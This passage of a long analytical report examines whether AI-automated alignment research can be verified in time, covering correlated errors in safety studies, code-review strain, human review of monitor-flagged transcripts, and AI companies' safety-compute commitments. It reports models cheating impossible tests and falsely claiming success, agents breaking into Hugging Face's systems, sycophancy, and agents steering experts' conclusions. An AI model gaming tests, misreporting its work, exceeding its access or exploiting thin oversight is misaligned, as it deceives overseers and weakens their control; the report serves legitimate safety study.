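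Researchers could start testing one of the unknown cases now. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI system to predict which new failures the next generation of models will have, using only what people knew about the previous generation. Several generations of models already exist, so researchers could hide the later failures from the system and check how many it predicts. If it did badly, people would have a reason to start looking for unfamiliar failures well before the crunch period.

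## Whether the results could be checked in time

In nearly all of these experiments, a program scored the agents' work, so they learned within minutes or hours how well they had done. No program can score answers to the questions that decide whether a new model is safe to use. If agents did ten years of alignment research in one year, people would have to read it and work out which results were right within that same year. This is the most serious objection to compression, because it holds even if the agents are cheap, capable and not trying to deceive anyone.

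### How honest work could give false assurance

The fullest version of the objection is in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They worry that a company might deploy a dangerous model because all the research about it looked good. They set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a solution, because the company would then know it had failed.

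One argument starts from how people judge different tasks. Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. People can also agree on whether a photograph contains a bus, although nobody could write down exactly how they tell. On a hard-to-check task, however, people may all make the same mistake, and asking more of them would not reveal it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, so a poll of them would have supported the idea. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

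Alignment research is full of such tasks because researchers cannot directly observe what they most want to know. They cannot find out whether a very capable model would cause a catastrophe if it had the chance without giving it that chance. They use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can infer from each result about the model they are worried about. Anthropic accepts that audits like Petri, which its automated researchers used, are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

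Capability researchers can check their results more easily because they can usually measure what they are trying to improve, but that advantage may be shrinking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Ten studies that share a flaw

Someone also has to combine all the proxies into one safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, an error in that theory may make them all wrong.

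Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten studies has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten studies wrongly clear a scheming model. If each study also errs independently 5.3% of the time when the theory is true, its total error rate is still 10%, but a scheming model now passes all ten about one time in 20.

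| Chance that the shared theory is false | Each study's error rate if the theory is true | Chance that a scheming model passes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 0% | 1 in 10 |

More labour would hardly help if a company used it to produce more of the same kind of evidence. If the theory has a 5% chance of being false, a company relying on a thousand studies based on it would still clear a scheming model one time in 20. A different kind of evidence would help much more. Adding one study that did not depend on the theory would cut the risk to one in 200, even if that study also erred 10% of the time.

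AI labour may not provide much of that variety. Wen and colleagues found that copies of one model tend to settle on similar ideas. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they were not all trained on the same data by the same company.

In practice, nobody knows what number to put in the first column. Reviewers can see that two papers use the same technique, but they may not notice an assumption that everyone in the field makes. That assumption could hold for every model so far and then fail for the next one, and all the studies relying on it would fail together. A company could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

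### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Human research also contains plenty of errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find, mainly because developers train agents partly on human approval. This training removes only the mistakes that people notice.

Suppose an agent's research would contain 100 errors before such training, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training then removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The research now has 30 errors instead of 100, but reviewers catch only a third of them. The training has not added any hidden errors in this example. The danger is that reviewers who find only 10 errors will conclude that the work is nearly clean. Training could also make matters worse by teaching the agent to be persuasive when it is wrong.

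Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Later agents might rely on arguments that people cannot follow. And reviewers with a lot to read will be tempted to skim.

There is little evidence for this part of the argument. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Models therefore sometimes present failure as success, but this doesn't establish that reviewers would be fooled, because the researchers knew in advance that the tasks were impossible. No one has measured whether AI-written alignment research contains more undetected errors than human research of the same difficulty.

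In most sciences, a hidden error eventually causes trouble for someone who builds on it, and researchers correct it. A wrong safety assessment might not become apparent until after the company has deployed the model. That is tolerable if the model is too weak to do lasting damage, so this part of the objection applies less to the agents of 2026 than to their successors. But those successors will depend on today's assessments if the companies follow the chain they have described.

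### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith considered the same difficulty a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) and was more hopeful. He thinks people have a good record of judging experimental science and mathematics, because data and formal rules limit which claims anyone can defend. Their record is much worse in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where they can do little but think. He considers much of alignment research to be ordinary experimental science, so people should be able to check it roughly as well as they check biology.

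Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental work first and use it to improve the checking. AI agents could run thousands of experiments on how to detect deception, how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and which methods help people judge work they do not fully understand. With better checks, people could trust AI with more of the conceptual research.

He also thinks critics often set the standard too high. The agents only have to match the best human alignment researchers, and people already evaluate research at that level. Evaluators can also consider how a result was produced. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because its authors have good reputations and it was peer reviewed. Similarly, people could trust an AI system's result if they had good evidence from its behaviour or its internal workings that it was trying to get the answer right.

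Both sides agree that experiments are easier to check than conceptual work, but they disagree about how much judgement experiments require. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing a model has to choose which bad behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to interpret the results. Each choice looks minor, but together they determine whether the test measures anything important. Carlsmith concedes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so it is unclear whose judgement an agent should match. He also accepts that a flaw in a safety assessment could do far more harm than a flaw in capability research, where a training run fails and the company tries again.

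Carlsmith's order of work seems right in either case, but it is largely serial. People have to trust the experiments before they can rely on the new checking methods, and they need those methods before they can trust the conceptual work. A company that started this sequence at the beginning of a twelve-month crunch period would reach the conceptual research with little time left to act on it. Carlsmith suggests that people could review the agents' work while it continues, and interrupt only when they find a problem. That would reduce waiting, but an error found three months later could mean redoing three months of work.

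### Can training or AI help fix the checking?

One possible remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill generalises to tasks they cannot. In Carlsmith's example, people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on difficulty 3.

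This is evidence, but the last step is still an extrapolation, and nobody can check the answers to see whether it worked. Bowkis and colleagues raise a further problem with training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent will have learned to predict the results of poor tests.

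The other remedy, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until they reach a narrow point of disagreement, and a person decides only that point. This should work well when a large claim breaks into smaller ones that are easier to judge. Carlsmith doubts that untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however much AI help they had.

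A safety assessment is hard to break down into smaller questions. Some of those questions, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, still need expert judgement. Existing methods also tend to combine the answers as steps in a logical argument, whereas safety evidence consists of probabilities that share sources of error. Debate might therefore help someone find the false assumption in one of the ten studies, but it gives them no reliable way to weigh all ten together.

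Researchers can test these remedies before the crunch period. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts questions that only experts can answer, then seeing whether AI help leads them to the right answers. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team uses AI to look for them. Both tests depend on people's considered judgements, so extra AI labour would probably shorten them less than it would shorten most alignment experiments.

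AI has already sped up one simpler form of checking, which is reproducing a paper's results. According to Anthropic, on a benchmark that supplies the code and data behind published papers, AI systems could reproduce the results about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. This kind of check would catch a miscalculated number or a program that does not run, but not an experiment that measures the wrong thing.

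### Software teams that sped up

The amount of reading might not by itself prevent a company from checking the results in time. Suppose 1,000 person-years of alignment research produce 4,000 papers, and a careful review of each takes two days. Reviewing them all within a year would take about 35 full-time reviewers. A company with 100 alignment researchers could manage that, but only if AI agents wrote no more papers per discovery than people do. If they wrote ten times as many, it would need about 350 reviewers.

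Software offers better evidence on what happens to review when production speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews). Over ten months, the monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44.

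The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

Careful reviewing increased in absolute terms, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number people commented on rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to almost 100.

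The company doubled its output and moved much of its checking to AI, yet developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes. The lack of an obvious drop in quality is encouraging for compressing safety work. But He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses hidden defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Customers also complain when software breaks, whereas a false conclusion in a report about a model's honesty could go unnoticed for a year.

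The evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that stayed steady from early 2024. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when contributors were weighted more equally, so a small number of very productive people may account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, although it had been only about 50% before such agents existed.

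*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of other open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers who had little history with the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Newcomers' work usually needs the most attention, though a busy project might reasonably approve small fixes with little review.

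Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. This probably speeds up their reviews and may improve them. But if the model that wrote a change also explains it to the reviewer, the explanation is likely to miss problems that the model missed when writing the code.

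### From more code to more releases

If checking and other human work hold projects back, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to a summary from MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but total use did not grow.

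Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If it were 0, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions. Kwa's formula for research at Anthropic implies an elasticity of 1. At 0.25, if the two inputs start with equal weight in the standard formula, unlimited AI effort with no extra human effort would raise output by only about 26%.

That figure would be strong evidence against compression if it applied to safety research, but it may not. The human effort in software includes deciding what to build and finding customers, neither of which has much to do with checking results. A release can also contain more than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain. People can also reorganise their work over several years, which an estimate from the early years of AI agents would miss. Still, safety research has at least one slow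 human step of its own, because somebody has to decide whether to believe the results.

### Fifty transcripts a week

AI companies already record far more agent activity than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues combine two of Anthropic's disclosures from 2026. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the share of transcripts flagged that the total is 50 to 100 million a week.

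The ratio is less alarming than it looks because AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so people should see the most worrying ones, and many of the rest are probably harmless. But there is little spare capacity for human review. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed a person's attention, clearing them at 50 a week would take almost two years. Anthropic could assign more reviewers in an emergency, but they would need to know what to look for.

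People can respond quickly to a clear alarm. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though it took two and a half hours to stop the run. Deciding whether a research conclusion is correct takes longer than deciding whether an agent broke a rule. The AI Security Institute built *Transect* (2026), a tool for reading the records of long AI evaluations, because reconstructing what an agent did can take a lot of time and expertise. AI can summarise the record, but the summary may be wrong, so the institute wants reviewers to check it against the transcript.

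Nobody outside the companies knows how accurate the human reviewers are. Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test at any company. They suggest a method from airport security. US authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays and count how many the screeners spot. An AI company could similarly plant known errors in safety studies. If reviewers missed half of the errors when their workload was light, the company would have little reason to trust them as the workload grew.

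Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI labs regularly report how well they oversee their agents, how much research AI does, and how they divide their computing power. These reports would at least show whether review was keeping up. At present, Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for someone to respond. Some of that waiting is harmless, because an engineer may have several sessions open at once. But a company in a race will want to reduce it, and the quickest way is to ask people for fewer decisions.

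### Experts who follow the agent

Even when people make the decisions, the agent may strongly influence what they decide. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this for Anthropic in a randomised trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each specialist worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advice programme had helped farms and recommend whether to expand or end it.

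The analysis involved four choices for which experts could defend either option, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to argue honestly for that option without altering any data.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Specialists who had already taken a position were 53 percentage points more likely to change it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. The agent's random preferences on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

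The agent's separate preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 points, which could have been due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the four choices is probably too large to depend on this late registration.

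It would be unfair to call these experts careless, because both options were reasonable, the cooperative did not exist, and arguing with the agent would have taken time for no obvious benefit. Someone deciding whether to deploy a powerful model would have much better reasons to resist. The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that have right and wrong answers. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. That comparison was not randomised, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

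For safety research, the bigger worry is that all the experts follow the agent in the same direction, not that any one of them follows it. In the trial, coin flips made the agents disagree with each other, but real copies of one model would usually lean the same way. The researchers warn that this could create a false consensus and make reviews of AI safety less independent. If a company asked ten experts to review a safety assessment and each used a copy of the same agent, it might get something closer to one opinion than ten. To reduce this risk, the researchers suggest that agents give the best arguments for both options, or ask for the expert's own view first.

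## What AI companies have done with safety work when time was short

Independent reviews take time and money, and so does nearly everything else that would make automated alignment research trustworthy. The plan assumes that companies will spend both during the crunch period, when their rivals are moving fastest. Since 2023, companies have faced smaller choices between safety work and speed, and their decisions are some evidence of what they would do then.

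### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI more capable than people. The team hoped to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a great deal of computing power. This was an early attempt at the companies' present plan. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

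OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It had to rely on the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between these reviews. Tech Brew cites later reporting by The New Yorker that the team got only 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

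The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 members other work. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and the company did not respond to his questions. But the sources agreed that the team was short of chips, and Leike said much the same under his own name. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back, but another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Either way, the pledge did not stop senior managers from putting the chips to other uses.

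The wording also made the pledge hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, giving the team 1–2% in its first year was consistent with the pledge, and nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken it until 2027. Similarly, if a company promises to do most of its safety work in the crunch period, nobody can show that it has broken the promise until that period comes.

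OpenAI had also tied the pledge to the computing power it had in July 2023. If its total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to prioritize testing models under development over theory for future ones. That is a reasonable research strategy, and DeepMind has since moved in the same direction. This strategy does not explain the refusals, because experiments on current models also need chips.

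### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic appears to be the only leading company that has published how much of its research computing goes to safety, which it estimated at about 6% for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, this is a share of the computing power for AI research and development, so it should exclude whatever Anthropic used to serve customers. A single week may be unusual, since a large training run could lower the percentage without any change in safety work.

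According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so safety's share of computing power does not measure the company's total effort on safety. This is a fair point about human researchers. If each safety researcher used a quarter as much computing power as each capability researcher, safety would have about 20% of the researchers while using 6% of the computing power.

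The point gets weaker as AI takes over the research, because AI agents need computing power to run. If running them took half of a company's research computing, a 6% share for safety could supply at most 12% of the agents' labour, and only if the safety agents ran no experiments.

In the same week, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing. The agents' safety work could have used anywhere from none to half of that 12%. This overlap between AI-driven research and safety research matters more for judging the plan than either published figure. Anthropic adds that it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, which leaves open what it would do if they did not.

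The nearest figure from OpenAI is an estimate that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which the company says it will not bill to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure covers monitoring models, not research into making them safe, and it is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023.

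### What a larger share would buy

When safety has a small share of a company's research labour, raising that share slows capability research only a little. Suppose agents do all the research, the company has a fixed amount of labour, and the exponent λ is 0.75 for both safety and capability work. If safety starts with a 6% share, the speeds of the two kinds of research would change as follows.

| Safety's share of research labour | Speed of safety research | Speed of capability research |
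|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 | 1 |
| 12% | 1.7 times | 0.95 times |
| 25% | 2.9 times | 0.84 times |
| 50% | 4.9 times | 0.62 times |

Doubling safety's share would make safety research about 70% faster and capability research 5% slower. The gain would be smaller if safety researchers had few good projects to give the extra agents, or if people could not check the results any faster.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed economic model, in which a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model also suggests that, among the tested rules that keep safety's share constant, the company would lose little by committing to one before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes AI more capable. This exception could be important because much alignment work also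 makes models more useful.

Gan also examines where the extra computing power should come from. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. The probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions, but the comparison suggests that a company could greatly improve safety without falling behind its rivals in research. It would still have to reduce its service to customers, and in Gan's model a regulator limits that reduction.

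### From six months of testing to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for testing new models before release. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but recently some were given less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The report relied on eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025), who said that the tests had become less thorough and that the company was putting fewer resources into reducing risks. One current tester said that this was a time for more caution.

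OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The claim about efficiency is plausible, since automation later made Anthropic's classifier tests much faster without making them worse.

But cutting the process from 26 weeks to less than one means speeding it up more than 26 times. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the steps that cannot be hurried took less than about one week of the original six months. Running a fixed set of questions might meet that condition, but finding out what a new model can do and deciding what the results mean probably would not.

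The comparison may exaggerate the cut in testing time, because OpenAI may have spent part of those six months on other work. The complaints about thoroughness and resources are harder to discount, since efficient automation should have given testers time to do more. The sources blamed competition, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with. It also says that testers had only days for OpenAI's new model, o3. In the crunch period, OpenAI would have more automation and probably more competition.

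### One promised safeguard, from promise to deadline

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, based the protections a model needed on how capable it was, and grouped those protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was meant to make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to stop people from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

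Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared ASL-3 protections although Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require them, because later models might. It launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without being sure that the model needed it. Anthropic writes that this allowed it to develop, test and refine the protections in advance. A written threshold apparently led a company under commercial pressure to do safety work early.

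Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements eight days before the launch. The earlier version covered theft by the company's own employees, but the new one left out theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Critics thought this suggested that Anthropic had not been meeting its earlier standard, which applied as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed ASL-3. There is not enough public information to tell whether they were right. The critics acknowledged that other companies had made weaker security commitments.

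The change is consistent with evidence from software that limits on access are hard to add late. Some of the employees involved also need the weights to do their jobs.

In 2023 Anthropic also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Opus 4 without keeping its earlier promises. An Anthropic employee answered that the current policy did specify ASL-4 thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, and that the company had tested Opus 4 against both. The journalist accepted that the thresholds existed but argued that the original promise had gone further. They disagree partly about how much a "definition" has to include, and Anthropic's ability to revise its own promises leaves more room for such disputes.

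The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the pledge in earlier versions as a commitment to stop building models if Anthropic could not make sure they were safe. According to *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a post on the personal blog gu-log, the new version dropped the promise not to train a model without a guarantee of safety. It replaced that promise with risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals.

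A serious argument for this change is that if one careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build the same model a few months later. The new goals have also produced results. Anthropic's classifier test was a large step towards one of them, which was to develop automated attacks that outdid hundreds of human participants in a bounty programme. Another goal was to have AI monitor all of the company's internal development for threats from insiders, including AI systems. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders in 2025, and now hoped that AI would help provide it.

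But a company can miss a goal much more easily than it can break a promise to stop training. The old pledge was also the part of the policy that would have forced Anthropic to give safety work more time if that work fell behind. Without that pledge, a company that isn't ready at the deadline can publish a risk report explaining this and continue training.

The July 2026 version includes a threshold that is met when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. In November, Anthropic wrote in a document for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the company had already met it. METR's access gave outsiders a basis for disagreeing with Anthropic, but Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has been met. The company was making that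 decision while preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Would companies switch?

None of the companies whose plans Cotra described to 80,000 Hours has committed a particular share of its AI labour to safety during the crunch period, so a company could follow its published plan and still use almost all of that labour for capabilities.

Sceptics expect companies to use human-level AI mostly to make AI more capable, because most of their human researchers already do that work. If most human-level AI labour should go to alignment, the same seems true of human labour now. Companies say they have to keep advancing to stay competitive. The first company to reach human-level AI will be able to give the same reason, since its nearest rival will probably be only months behind, and it may keep doing so until its models are too dangerous to control.

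A company that pushes capabilities now and plans to switch to safety work later would be switching when it had the most to give up. It might argue that the plan makes sense because present models are probably too weak to cause irreversible harm, while human-level ones might not be. But OpenAI failed to keep a much smaller promise of chips for safety work in 2023, when the danger was further off and the chips were worth less to its business than they would be in a race to automate research.

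Others think no switch is necessary. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on alignment, and then gains AI labour equivalent to 100,000 researchers. Keeping alignment's share at 5% would give it the equivalent of 5,000 researchers, a hundredfold increase. Capability research would also get a hundred times as much labour, but a shortage of computing power might hold it back more than alignment. Anthropic's caveat about the 6% supports this, since research that needs less computing power should gain more from extra labour. However, the need for people to check results may hold alignment back more than capabilities. So a constant share could be enough if checking is easy, but probably not if most of the remaining work is conceptual.

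The best counterargument is that companies cannot make money from unsafe models. Customers will not give an agent access to their files if it might delete them or lie about what it has done. Agents that cheat on experiments would also waste computing power in a company's own research. On this view, a company that wanted only to win the race would still have to spend heavily on alignment.

OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 gives this argument some support. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some training for two weeks and shifted resources towards safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The pause came at a bad time for the business. 刘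 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter, and that investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's.

But the commercial incentive works best on failures that customers or the public can see. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o agree enthusiastically with almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update after people complained. According to Obsolete, an employee had boasted days earlier that the company had never shipped an update to that model so quickly. The pressure to please customers may have helped cause the problem as well as fix it, since many people enjoy flattery.

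The commercial argument is weaker for scheming, because a model that behaved well until it had a chance to take control would be an excellent product until then. Its developer would see no complaints or lost sales that might prompt a fix. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect heavy spending on reliability, but much less reason to expect heavy spending on addressing the failures that the safety assessment is meant to find.

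### What companies' own figures cannot show

Some people want companies to commit in advance to giving safety a set share of their computing power. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes 25% once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. That comparison is loose, and ptd considers the proposal plainly insufficient, but committing to a specific share at a specific score would at least avoid the ambiguity of OpenAI's pledge.

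A company would still have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI could count its monitoring as safety work and report a much larger share without doing more research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a standard definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else.

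Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that outside auditors should check such figures. A company could mislead auditors by misreporting what its known chips were doing, or by doing the work on chips they did not know about. Auditors would therefore need a full inventory of the company's computing power and a record of how it used each part.

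The 6% figure may be easier to check than most other claims about safety. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic regards computing power as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. The company plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Until they do, the figure is the company's own estimate for a week it selected. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes at the start of its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company against its own charter, that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith".

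Companies also choose when to publish, so a company that reported its safety share in quiet months could stop when competition became intense and outsiders most needed the figure. If companies reported regularly, outsiders would easily notice a gap, and after several years they could see whether safety's share rose or fell as AI took over more of the research. The reports would not measure the quality of the work. A company could meet a 25% target with thousands of studies that all relied on the same mistaken theory, and an auditor who counted only chips would not detect the problem.

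## What a late period of safety work would need: time and preparation

A company that moved most of its AI labour to safety work would still need enough months to use that labour. It would also need things that extra labour cannot produce quickly, such as secure computers and people trained to judge the results. Time became scarcer during 2026 because AI research sped up.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

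The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

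In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised the team.

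Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval leaves out some uncertainty about the method. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

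The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 could be the better estimate for Anthropic.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

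Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been redacted, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public benchmark data are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so anyone who accepts the doubling is partly trusting METR. METR's sole control of its methods and conclusions is some reason to trust it.

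Anthropic's own measure of automation has risen even more steeply. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. IT之家 explains that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below the top, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

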